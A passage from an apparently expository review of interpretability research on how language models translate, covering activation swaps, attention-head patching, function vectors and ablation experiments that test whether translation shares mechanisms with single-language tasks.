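They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and 12 exchanges for each question, or 192 trials in all. The expected answer became the most probable in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Countries worked best and number words worst. Exchanges tended to fail when the original word's direction was only weakly active beforehand, so either the model uses other representations for those words or the chosen directions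 describe them badly.

Another experiment shows that a model can use the same information by different routes for different tasks. The researchers used eight passages, none of which named the language it was written in. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the model's representation of *Spanish* with that of *French* at the tokens of the question. The model then reported that the passage was in French, and when the question called for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

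The model must therefore have at least one other representation of the passage's language, which it uses to continue the text. So if an experimenter finds a direction for *French* by asking questions about languages, and changing it doesn't affect the language of a translation, that doesn't show that translation has its own task signal, because ordinary French writing might not depend on that direction either.

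The Anthropic researchers also removed the ten most active of these directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet became much worse at translating, summarising, completing analogies and answering questions that take several steps, scoring well below an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a smaller model. It could still judge whether sentences were grammatical almost as well as before.

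Translation thus seems to depend on the same broad class of representations as several single-language tasks. But the ten directions differed from token to token, so two tasks could both be impaired without sharing any direction. The impaired tasks also mostly required free writing, while the others mostly required choosing an answer or finding it in a text. The result is a reason not to use grammar judgement as the only comparison in translation experiments, since the model apparently needs little of this content to judge grammar.

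### Designing a swap between tasks

None of these experiments moves content from the place where a translation mechanism might act into a single-language task. The following design would. The donor is a translation prompt:

```
English: "bread" - Français: "pain"
English: "window" - Français: "fenêtre"
English: "hammer" - Français: "
```

The recipient is a prompt that names categories, and stays in English throughout:

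```
Word: "rose" - Category: "flower"
Word: "salmon" - Category: "fish"
Word: "oak" - Category: "
```

Left alone, the model should answer *marteau* to the first prompt and *tree* to the second. The experimenter copies a state from the first to the second, either at the last token of the word or at the final quotation mark. The output shows which parts of the donor's state took effect:

| Output | Where its parts came from | Interpretation |
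|---|---|---|
| *tool* | Donor's word, recipient's task | The category task can use content from a translation prompt |
| *tree* | Recipient's word and task | The state had no usable content, or the model read *oak* elsewhere |
| *marteau* | Donor's word and task | The state brought the task signal or the finished answer with it |
| *chêne* (oak) | Recipient's word, donor's task | The state brought the task signal but no content |
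| *outil* (tool) | Donor's word and output language, recipient's task | The signal for French moved, but the signal to translate did not |
| Unrelated text | Neither prompt | The state is unusable in this task, or the swap itself did the damage |

In the reverse experiment, the category prompt for *oak* is the donor and the translation prompt for *hammer* is the recipient. The swap succeeds if the model outputs *chêne*, while *tree* would mean that the swap transferred the category task along with the word. It helps to run both directions because the tasks don't need equally detailed content. A state that encoded only "some kind of tree" would be enough to name the category but not to choose between *chêne* and *sapin* (fir). The near misses that Körner and colleagues found suggest that such vague content occurs, so failure in the reverse direction alone would be weak evidence for a translation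 mechanism.

The swap also needs baselines. A same-task donor, here another category prompt for *hammer*, shows how well the swap can work when the task doesn't change. An unrelated donor, such as a translation prompt for *bread*, shows how often the model says *tool* for other reasons. If $p$ is the probability of *tool* after each swap, the share of the possible transfer that survives the change of task is

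$$R = \frac{p_{\text{cross-task}} - p_{\text{unrelated}}}{p_{\text{same-task}} - p_{\text{unrelated}}}.$$

Suppose the probabilities are 60% for the cross-task donor, 75% for the same-task donor and 5% for the unrelated one. $R$ is then 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79. The model's accuracy without any swap would be the wrong baseline, because swapping can itself lower accuracy. Even when Körner and colleagues used donors with exactly the recipient's language pair, accuracy was often lower than in ordinary translation.

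The experimenter should repeat the swaps at several layers, and at each layer also insert the donor's state into another translation prompt. Account C predicts that at some layers the state will still work in the translation prompt but not in the category prompt, even though swaps between category prompts succeed. If the state fails in every recipient prompt, the swap has probably damaged it, and the failure isn't evidence for or against any of the accounts.

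The main difficulty is that the swapped state may also carry the task signal. In Llama 2, information about the output language reaches the final quotation mark at about layer 12, and information about the word arrives at about layer 16. Any state taken from that position that contains the word therefore also contains the signal to write in the donor's output language. That signal could make the model answer *marteau* even if the model could use the content to name categories.

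The task signal interferes much less at the position of the word itself. When Dumas and colleagues moved a word's states from a German-to-Italian prompt into a prompt for translation into Chinese, the output was in Chinese, not Italian. But a translation mechanism may not yet have acted at that position, so a swap there can't exclude account C. At the positions where a swap could exclude it, the task signal interferes.

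Subtraction might solve this. The experimenter inserts

$$h' = h_{\text{category}}(\text{oak}) + h_{\text{translation}}(\text{hammer}) - h_{\text{translation}}(\text{oak}).$$

If each state is the sum of a content part and a signal part, the two translation signals cancel, and $h'$ contains *hammer* with the signal to name a category. The states may not be such simple sums, which the experimenter can check by applying the same difference to translation prompts with another output language. Suppose it turns *oak* into *hammer* in those prompts but has no effect in category prompts, while a difference between two category states does work in category prompts. Then the two tasks represent the content differently at that layer. Exchanging only two directions, as the Anthropic researchers did, also avoids transferring most of the task signal, but it can miss content that lies outside those directions.

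## Finding the attention heads that translation depends on

Dumas and colleagues moved whole residual-stream states, so their swaps don't show which attention heads put the content and the task signal there. To find out, experimenters patch heads one at a time between two prompts. Patching a head whose output is the same in both prompts changes nothing, even if translation depends on it, so the choice of prompts determines which heads experimenters can find.

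An experimenter could change the prompt that ends with "The soup is too hot" in any of these ways:

| Change | What stays the same | Heads that patching can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "The train is late" replaces the last English sentence | The examples and both languages | Heads that carry the content |
| Correct translations into Spanish and Hindi replace the French example answers | The last sentence, and the match in meaning within each example | Heads that signal "write French" |
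| Unrelated French sentences replace the example answers | The last sentence and the output language | Heads that signal "restate the line above" |

When changing the example answers, the experimenter also has to replace the labels "English:" and "French:" with neutral ones such as "Q:" and "A:". Otherwise the model may infer the task from the labels alone.

### Changing the source sentence

Brinton and colleagues changed the last source sentence and left everything else alone. They took a correct translation $r$ and compared its log-probability after the matching prompt, $p_{\text{orig}}$, and after the same prompt with a different last sentence, $p_{\text{cf}}$:

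$$M = \log p(r \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log p(r \mid p_{\text{cf}})$$

Each term is a sum over all the tokens of $r$. Suppose "La soupe est trop chaude" has a log-probability of −4 after the soup sentence and −24 after the train sentence, so that $M$ is 20. The experimenter now takes one head's output at the final colon of the train prompt, $z_{\text{cf}}$, and inserts it at the same place in the run on the soup prompt, where the head's own output was $z_{\text{orig}}$. The head's indirect effect is

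$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = M(z_{\text{orig}}) - M(z_{\text{cf}}).$$

If the insertion lowers the log-probability from −4 to −5, $M$ falls to 19 and the effect is 1, so the head's own output made the translation about 2.7 ($e^1$) times as probable.

This applies generative causal mediation. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method to find components that control a property of a long answer, such as whether it is in verse or prose. The method scores the whole answer, which also suits translation because no single word carries the meaning of a sentence.

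Exact patching would have been expensive. With 100 examples in each of 56 translation directions, Llama's 1,024 heads would take about 5.7 million patched runs. Brinton and colleagues used attribution patching instead. It estimates the effect from $g$, the gradient of $M$ at the head's own output, which measures how fast $M$ changes when that output changes slightly:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(z) = g \cdot (z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{cf}})$$

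For each example, two forward runs give the outputs of all heads on both prompts, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

The estimate is accurate only if $M$ changes at a constant rate between the two outputs. Suppose that $M = 5 - 6s + 3s^2$, where $s$ is the fraction of the way from the matching output to the mismatched one. The true effect is $M(0) - M(1) = 3$, but the slope at the start is −6, so attribution patching gives 6. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with the exact effects for connections between components and found that the estimates were also about twice as large. They explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, so the error was not a uniform scaling, which would have left the ranking intact.

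Averaging the slope over several points along the way gives a better estimate. In the example, the slopes at $s = 0.25$ and $s = 0.75$ are −4.5 and −1.5, and their average of −3 gives the correct effect. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses integrated gradients, a method of this kind, to find its circuits. For the search by Brinton and colleagues, exact patching of the few dozen leading heads would also check the ranking with little compute.

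### The same heads in 56 directions

The 56 directions were all the ordered pairs of English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew. A head could score highly because it makes fluent French more probable regardless of the source sentence, so Brinton and colleagues ran three controls. In the copying control, the correct output was a copy of the source sentence. In the other two, the output being scored did not match the source sentence. It was in a different language from the source in one control and in the same language in the other.

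The average absolute effect in translation was 3.0 times the effect in the mismatched cross-language control over all of Llama's heads, and 5.2 times over the top ten. The ratios for Aya were 2.5 and 4.3. All ten leading heads in Llama were in layers 13 and 14, while Aya's were in layers 15 to 20. These are the average absolute effects of Llama's five leading heads:

| Layer and head | Translation | Mismatched, other language | Copying | Mismatched, same language |
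|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 18 | 1.076 | 0.204 | 0.137 | 0.045 |
| 13, 0 | 0.843 | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| 14, 29 | 0.751 | 0.130 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| 14, 31 | 0.685 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.023 |
| 13, 13 | 0.690 | 0.140 | 0.064 | 0.024 |

Positive and negative effects can't cancel in an average of absolute values, so the controls would be above zero even if the heads had no consistent effect there. The effects also varied widely between heads. The strongest head in Llama had 60 to 162 times the effect of the median head, depending on the direction.

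Nearly the same heads ranked highest in every translation direction. Nine of Llama's ten leading heads were in the top 30 in all 56 directions, and the tenth was in the top 30 in 55. A head that favoured the correct translation in one direction also did so in almost all the others. Hebrew and Hindi differed most from the rest.

This counts against account D, in which each language pair has its own mapping. It doesn't rule D out, because one head could carry French and Hindi content in incompatible codes, as the shared layers of the early neural systems did. But Feucht and colleagues found that the outputs of concept induction heads still worked when moved between prompts in different languages, which makes incompatible codes less likely.

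Both prompts used the same examples and languages, so the search picks out heads whose output depends on the content. It can't find a head that only signals "write French". It also covers only one position, the final colon, as Brinton and colleagues acknowledge. When the model is about to write *chaude*, its heads can attend to the English sentence again, and the search would miss a head that fetches "hot" only at that point.

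The results in the copying column fit poorly with the interlingua hypothesis. The strongest head's effect is about eight times as large in translation as in copying (1.076 against 0.137). This head typically changes the probability of the correct translation by a factor of about 2.9, but that of a correct copy by only about 1.15. Across Llama's ten leading heads, the effect in translation is between 4 and 12 times the effect in copying. Brinton and colleagues call these heads "translation-specific", but they also argue that the heads serve other tasks.

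Removing these heads and measuring other tasks is a better test of account A than comparing the heads' effects on translation and copying. If A is true and the heads carry general content, one might expect them to matter whenever the output has to express that content, even when it repeats the source. A large effect in translation and a small one in copying therefore looks more like the mechanism in account C. But a model can copy a sentence without using its meaning, so heads that carry general content could still have little effect on copying.

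### Changing the language or the meaning of the examples

Lasnier and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the last source sentence and changing the example answers. They used five examples with neutral labels. To find what they call language heads, they replaced each answer with a correct translation into a language other than the intended one. To find translation heads, they replaced each answer with an unrelated sentence in the intended language. They then ran the model on the corrupted prompt $\tilde{c}$, replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts, $\bar{a}$, and measured how much more probable the correct next token $y$ became:

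$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde{c},\, a \leftarrow \bar{a}) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{c})$$

The model's predictions under the two prompts may differ at only some of a translation's many tokens. Lasnier and colleagues therefore gave the model the reference translation one token at a time under both prompts, and patched at the point where its predictions differed most. The choice of position mattered little. In Gemma-3-4B, patching at the first token gave the same two leading language heads, though steering smaller models worked better with some positions than with others.

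This procedure restores a signal to a prompt that lacks it, whereas Brinton and colleagues estimated the effect of removing information. The two methods can give different results when heads duplicate each other. Suppose two heads both signal "write French", and either is enough. Restoring either head's signal to a corrupted prompt brings French back, so the search finds both. Removing either head's signal from a correct prompt has no effect, because the other remains, so a search by removal would miss both.

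In each of the 20 directions, only five to ten heads, fewer than 1% of the total, had clearly larger effects than the rest. They were largely the same heads in every direction, but every direction was into or out of English. The language heads and the translation heads were mostly different. The top 5% of heads for each had a Jaccard similarity of 0.13, so they shared about 23% of their members, compared with about 5% for two random sets of that size.

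The outputs of the two groups also encoded different things. Lasnier and colleagues converted the average output of Gemma-3-4B's strongest language head into tokens. For translation into French, these included *French*, *Québec* and *France*. The strongest translation head produced a mix of tokens in many scripts, and the mix was much the same for several target languages. In Gemma-3-12B, the average outputs of the strongest language head were similar mainly when the target language was the same.

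Lasnier and colleagues made Gemma-3-12B translate without an instruction or examples by adding the average outputs of only about 1% of the heads from each group. The translations were about as good as those produced with a written instruction naming both languages. Adding the outputs of only one group gave poor results. Translation therefore required both signals, "restate this" and "write French", and each group supplied one of them.

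They also set the heads' outputs to zero while the prompt did contain an instruction. The damage depended on the direction:

| Heads removed | From English into other languages | From other languages into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapsed, and the model mixed several languages in one sentence | Quality fell gradually, and the output stayed in English |
| Translation heads | Quality fell more gradually, with repeated source text and poor translations | Quality collapsed, but the output stayed in English |

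Removing random heads did much less harm. Lasnier and colleagues say the columns differ because English is the model's default language, so the model needs the language heads mainly to override that default. If so, a search that tested only translation into English could easily underestimate the importance of language heads.

Neither of these contrasts changes the content, so a head that only carries the meaning of the last sentence should score close to zero. This may explain an apparent disagreement with Liu and colleagues (2026), who identified heads that link each word of a translation to the corresponding source word. Lasnier and colleagues searched the same small Qwen model and did not find those heads, which they attribute to the different aims of the two searches. Running Lasnier and colleagues' search on Llama-3.1-8B would also be useful, to see whether the heads that Brinton and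 colleagues found for content are absent from both groups.

The two signals fit account A if other tasks also use them, and account B if part of the signal occurs only in translation. To test this, we could give the model an English sentence and add both the translation heads' outputs and the language heads' outputs for English. If the model paraphrased the sentence, the translation heads' signal would be a general instruction to restate. If it copied the sentence unchanged, the result would be harder to interpret.

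### Replacing the name of the target language

A search can also mix several contrasts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, studied single words in Llama-2-7B. They compared prompts such as these:

```
English: "cloud" - 中文: "
English: "cloud" - Nothing: "
```

The label in the first line is the Chinese word for "Chinese". Replacing it with "Nothing" removes the instructions both to translate and to write Chinese, so this contrast can't separate the two signals. Zhang and colleagues patched one head at a time, measured how much the score of the correct word changed, and counted the head as crucial if the change exceeded 1%. Fewer than 5% of heads did, mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. The sets of crucial heads overlapped by more than 60% when two translation directions shared a source or target language, and by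 more than 70% for opposite directions such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese.

Lasnier and colleagues analysed the same model and classified four of Zhang and colleagues' five leading heads as language heads, as one would expect when the search for heads works by deleting the name of the language. Another of Zhang and colleagues' leading eight was Lasnier and colleagues' third translation head. But the head that Zhang and colleagues found most important, in the final layer, had almost no effect in either of the newer contrasts.

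Averaging may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues classified the crucial heads by the tokens they attended to: "indicator heads" attend to language names and punctuation, "positional heads" to neighbouring tokens, and "source heads" to the word to be translated. Although "cloud" is in both prompts, a source head's output changes when "Nothing" replaces the label if the head fetches the word only when the prompt calls for a translation. A contrast in the task signal can therefore reveal a head that carries content. The averages that Lasnier and colleagues inserted contained little about any particular sentence, so their search would tend to miss such heads.

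Zhang and colleagues then trained only the crucial heads on human translations, and compared this with training all the model's parameters or an equal number in random components. The table shows BLEU scores, except for the last column, which gives accuracy on MMLU, the English exam on which GlobalMMLU is based:

| Parameters trained | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Czech | MMLU after Chinese-to-English training |
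|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 45.9 |
| All | 20.4 | 27.9 | 20.2 | 42.6 |
| Crucial heads | 21.3 | 27.6 | 20.8 | 46.0 |
| Random components | 16.9 | 22.7 | 15.8 | 45.9 |

The heads trained for the Czech test came from a search on English to Chinese, yet training them worked as well as training the whole model. This again suggests that the important heads are not tied to one language pair. However, training random components produced about 70% of the same gain for Czech and about two thirds for German, so much of what the model learned could be stored almost anywhere in the model. The unchanged exam score is weak evidence that the crucial heads serve only translation, because training random components left it unchanged as well.

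### When the model has recognised the task

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, studied the task signal by blocking attention rather than patching. From a chosen layer onwards, the model could not attend to the instruction or the examples, but it could still attend to the source sentence. If translation still works, earlier layers must already have passed on what the model needs from the examples. They used neutral labels instead of language names, because stronger models could translate from the names alone.

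In the original Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, blocking attention in the early layers gave BLEU scores close to 0. In the middle layers, moving the block a little later raised the score by more than 20 points. The scores then levelled off at around layer 14 for French to English and around layer 18 for English to French. The later layer for English to French is consistent with the idea that the model needs a stronger signal to write in a language other than English.

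Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the source sentence along with the examples. This hurt translation even when the blocking began at much later layers, and in Llama the scores never fully reached those of the unmodified model. After the model has encoded the task, it still has to get content from the source sentence. This agrees with the order that Dumas and colleagues saw in Llama 2, where the output language was determined before the word.

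In another experiment, Sia and colleagues trained switches to turn heads off while preserving translation quality, and could turn off only about 10% of them. This helps interpret the small numbers of heads found in the other searches. A few heads can account for most of the difference between two prompts even when translation depends on most of the others, because comparing the prompts doesn't reveal heads that do the same thing in both.

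### Shuffling the example answers

The procedure that Lasnier and colleagues extended to sentences came from research on function vectors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that tell a model which task the examples demonstrate. They studied more than 40 simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French word translation. They chose the heads as Opiełka and colleagues later did, by patching average outputs from correct prompts into prompts with shuffled example answers. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads, the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their averages:

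$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they used ten heads. Without examples, the model got 5.5% of answers right on average across six tasks. Adding the vector for the relevant task in an early-middle layer raised this to 57.5%.

Brinton and colleagues cite this work as evidence for components that are selective for translating words. But Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect over all the tasks and used the same ten for each. The translation vector is specific to translation, but the heads that produce it also produce the vectors for antonyms and capitals. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, also averaged each head's score over 37 tasks. Averaging across tasks favours heads that serve many of them and could miss a head that serves only translation.

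Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, therefore provide a more relevant test, because they ran the search on translation alone. They used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya, and made separate vectors for English to French, German and Spanish. A correct prompt and its shuffled version would look like this:

```
Correct:  lemon - citron, book - livre, spoon - cuillère, hammer -
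Shuffled: lemon - livre, book - cuillère, spoon - citron, hammer -
```

Both prompts contain the same French words and end with the same English word. They differ in whether each answer means the same as the word beside it. The contrast therefore selects heads that signal "give a word with this meaning", and there's no reason for those heads to be specific to French. The vector could still contain some information about French, because it sums the heads' entire average outputs, including anything that is the same in both prompts.

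Laiyk and colleagues added each vector to prompts without examples and tested 120 English words in ten target languages. They measured how far the correct translation moved up the model's list of possible next tokens. A move from 900th to 200th place, for example, is a gain of 700. Vectors from a single translation direction improved the average position of the correct word in all ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and worked best in the middle layers. When Gemma received *spoon*, the tokens that gained most included the Portuguese *colher*, the Spanish *cuchara* and the French *cuillère*.

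The three vectors also came from mostly the same heads. Of the top ten heads, eight were shared by all translation directions in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Sets of ten heads picked at random from hundreds would have almost no overlap. But all the directions started from English, so some of these heads might be specific to reading English.

Laiyk and colleagues then removed the signal. With $u$ as the function vector scaled to length 1, they subtracted the part of the residual stream that lay along it:

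$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot u)\,u$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes everything in that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Correct translations moved down the list, including those in languages that were not used to make the vector. Laiyk and colleagues also tested the altered models on eleven multiple-choice benchmarks, covering science, common sense, reading and exam questions in three languages. They report that scores changed by at most 1 to 2 percentage points, though their table shows one larger drop, from 73% to 70% for Gemma on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

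This is the best evidence so far for account B. The vector can't carry the content of any one prompt, because it is an average over prompts about many different words. It works for many target languages, so it isn't a mapping for one language pair. If it were made up of signals that other tasks also use, as in account A, removing it should have lowered scores more on at least some of the benchmarks. These experiments can't rule out that the vector also switches on a translation mechanism of the kind in account C.

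There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. A word's rank among many thousands of tokens is a much more sensitive measure than accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A word that moves from 5,000th to 10,000th place registers as a large loss, although the model wouldn't have written it in either case. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the correct answer can become much less probable without lowering accuracy, as long as it stays more probable than the other options. A fair comparison would measure the change in the correct answer's log-probability on every task. It would also remove random directions, to show how much harm deleting any one direction does. The models were also small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the result holds for whole sentences.

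The benchmarks are also unsuitable for testing account A, because none of them requires the model to restate a word. Losing a general signal to do so would therefore not affect the scores. Laiyk and colleagues' lists of promoted words suggest that the signal may be general. In Gemma, the words that gained most included *refrigerator* for *fridge*, *eatery* for *restaurant*, and *ladle* and *teaspoon* for *spoon*, all of them English. If removing the vector harmed the model's ability to give English synonyms as much as its ability to translate, the signal would be for restating meaning in general, and most of the evidence for account B would be lost.

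## Removing components and testing other tasks

Laiyk and colleagues removed a translation signal from small models and found that scores on other tasks hardly changed. Brinton and colleagues instead report damage to several tasks at once, which is their main causal evidence that translation and single-language tasks share mechanisms. Neuropsychologists have long had the same problem interpreting the effects of brain injuries, and their distinctions are useful here.

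### Single and double dissociation

People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but still understand speech. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes this contrast as strong evidence that the brain processes grammar and meaning separately. The same reasoning applies to a model that loses one of two sets of attention heads. The scores in this table are invented:

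| Task | Intact model | Without set 1 | Without set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 30 | 15 | 29 |
| Grammar judgement (accuracy) | 95% | 94% | 70% |

Removing set 1 halves the translation score but barely affects grammar, which is a single dissociation. This doesn't prove that set 1 is used only for translation. Writing a whole sentence may be easier to disrupt than choosing between two sentences, so removing any set of this size might lower the translation score first. The results for set 2 rule out that explanation, because removing it harms grammar but not translation. Together, the two results form a double dissociation, so each task must depend at least partly on components that the other can do without.

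Damage to both tasks is harder to interpret. If removing ten heads harms translation and question answering, five of the heads might serve only translation and the other five only question answering. A single head might also do different work in each task, or the heads might do something that every task needs. Li and Subramani found three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks. One of them attended 7.9 times as much to the token that marks the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, so we learn little about how the model performs either of two tasks from finding this head in both circuits.

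*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an overlap can be misleading. For each of two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich, the researchers looked for sets of heads whose removal made a model's output resemble a type of aphasia. In GPT-2 XL, the two sets for Wernicke's aphasia contained 244 and 188 heads and shared 92, compared with about 38 expected by chance. But removing only the shared heads didn't produce the impairment on either task. Of 18 such shared sets, only one produced the intended impairment on both tasks.

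Whether tasks appear to share components can also depend on the measure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compared the components in different tasks' circuits and found no clear separation between grammatical tasks and other uses of language. A division began to appear when it tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task, with circuits for grammatical tasks doing better on other grammatical tasks than on the rest.

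### Removing the heads that favour correct translations

For each of eight target languages, Brinton and colleagues selected the ten heads that most increased the probability of correct translations into that language. They replaced each head's output, at every token position, with its average over translation prompts. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads from the same layers.

Removing the chosen heads lowered BLEU for all eight target languages in both Llama and Aya, by roughly twice as much as removing ten random heads from the same layers. So the chosen heads matter for translation, but removing random ones also hurts it.

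Brinton and colleagues then tested the same heads on 400 GlobalMMLU questions per language. As with MultiBLiMP, they measured a margin, this time between the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. Removing the translation heads reduced this margin more than removing random heads did. They call this preliminary evidence that both tasks use what these heads compute. The result fits account A, because the model has to understand the text of an exam question, and the answer is in the same language as the question.

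The results for grammar are much weaker. These are the average changes in the MultiBLiMP margin over the eight languages:

| Heads removed | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that favour correct translations | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Ten that oppose correct translations | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

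The intact models' margins averaged 8.64 for Llama and 7.08 for Aya. Removing the heads that favour correct translations reduced the margin by about 1% in Llama and 0.4% in Aya. In Aya, removing random heads reduced it more. Removing the heads that favour correct translations reduced the margin more than removing random heads in four of the eight languages for Llama and in three for Aya.

The paper's main text makes a stronger claim, that these heads "strongly mediate" a model's ability to write grammatically in a single language. Its conclusion repeats that they overlap with components for grammatical behaviour. The paper concedes in a footnote that the effect on MultiBLiMP is smaller and that the heads "are not completely task-agnostic". It acknowledges in an appendix that the effect is about as large as the control's, and relies instead on the effect's direction, since the margin fell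 in all eight languages in both models. But removing random heads also lowered the margin in seven of the eight languages in each model, so the direction isn't good evidence either. The eight languages also aren't independent tests, because nearly the same heads rank highest in every translation direction.

The grammar result therefore doesn't support the claim in the main text, but it isn't strong evidence against account A either. Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet suggested that a model needs little of a sentence's content to judge its grammar, so heads that carry content could be essential for translation and exam questions but make little difference to judging grammar.

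Removing the heads that oppose correct translations had a clearer effect. It raised the grammar margin in every language in both models, and always by more than removing random heads did. These heads evidently affect both tasks, but they may do so by making the model less confident in general. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes earlier work on a head like this in GPT-2 small, which suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. Removing such a head would favour both correct translations and grammatical sentences, even though the head carries no representation of what a sentence means. An experimenter could check this on sentence pairs where the model prefers the ungrammatical version. If the heads only moderate confidence, removing them should strengthen those wrong preferences too.

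### Two ways to copy a word

Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence from ablation that translation uses some of the same components as single-language tasks. They started from the theory that people can read either by converting letters into sounds or by recognising a word's meaning directly. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could still access the meanings of words but could no longer read them letter by letter. They asked whether language models likewise have two ways to copy text, one token at a time or by whole words.

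They looked for the responsible heads with prompts of this form, where "waxwing" consists of the tokens *w*, *ax* and *wing*:

```
Clean:      [random tokens A] w ax wing
            [random tokens A] w
Corrupted:  [random tokens B]
            [random tokens A] w
```

In the clean prompt, the model can predict *ax* by looking back at the first line. In the corrupted prompt it can't, because the first line has nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token of the clean prompt's second line, just before *w*, and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. If $c_2$ is the second token of the name, the head's concept copying score is the average over 1,024 names of

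$$P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}).$$

A head that passes on only the next token would make *w* more probable at that position, so a head that makes *ax* more probable one position later must have passed on more of the word. To compute the token copying score, the researchers replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

Few heads scored highly on both measures. When the model was about to copy a word, token induction heads mostly attended to the next token to be copied, while concept induction heads attended to the word's last token, where models tend to gather the meaning of the whole word.

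The researchers then removed the leading heads of each kind and tested the model on lists of ten words. Instead of averages from translation prompts, they used averages over 1,024 ordinary documents. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translating words into English | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Giving synonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
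| Giving antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |

This is a double dissociation between tasks that need a word's meaning and a task that needs only its exact form. Translation falls in the first group, along with finding synonyms and antonyms within English. General damage can't easily explain why the model got worse at all three, because it could still copy. The researchers found the concept heads using names in a copying task, with no translations, yet removing those heads harmed translation. This strengthens the case for shared representations, because that search should not have found a mechanism that serves only translation, as in account C.

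The separation was less clean in some other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated. Llama-2-7b was already poor at synonyms, so its drop in performance on that task is less informative. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with translation too.

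### The same damage from different heads

Removing function-vector heads, which signal the task, harmed translation about as much as removing concept heads. Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two groups by copying their outputs from one translation prompt into another. When they copied the outputs of about 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model wrote "child", still in Chinese. When they copied the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

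The effect of the function-vector heads depended on the languages, since swapping them between the Spanish-to-Italian and Japanese-to-Chinese prompts did not make the model write Italian. The two groups of heads also overlap, since in each Llama model the same head came first in both rankings.

A translation score would therefore fall after either removal, although the model would lose the word in one case and the instruction about what to do with it in the other. The errors are more informative than the score. Gemma mixed languages when Lasnier and colleagues removed its language heads. When they removed its translation heads instead, it kept to French but left out information. This is a double dissociation within translation, which BLEU alone would not have shown.

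An experimenter could also copy the concept heads' outputs from an English synonym prompt about *child* into the Japanese-to-Chinese translation prompt. If the model then wrote the Chinese word for "child", it would be using the same representation of the word, as well as the same heads, for both tasks.

### Why paraphrase is a better comparison than copying

A model can copy English text with its token heads alone, so copying is a weak test of whether the heads that carry meaning are specific to translation. Feucht and colleagues showed that models can also use the heads that carry meaning for this task. When they removed 32 token heads and asked the models to copy text, the models paraphrased it. Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b turned a short Python loop into a one-line expression that does the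 same thing.

The token heads could supply the words during copying, which may explain why the translation heads that Brinton and colleagues found had so little effect on it. An experimenter could test this by removing the token heads and then measuring the translation heads' effects on copying again. Those effects should grow if the translation heads carry general content and stay small if they serve only translation.

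A simpler solution is to compare translation with paraphrase in one language. The model might have to restate "The shop is closed on Mondays" as "You can't buy anything there at the start of the week". The two sentences share so few words that copying tokens doesn't help, so the model has to use the meaning. The output is still a full sentence, as in translation, but the language stays the same. The table shows what each account predicts if an experimenter removes heads that handle content in English-to-French translation:

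| Comparison task | What it shares with the translation | Account A | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying English | Reading English, but the meaning is optional | Little harm | Little harm |
| Paraphrasing English | Reading English and using the meaning | Harm | Little harm |
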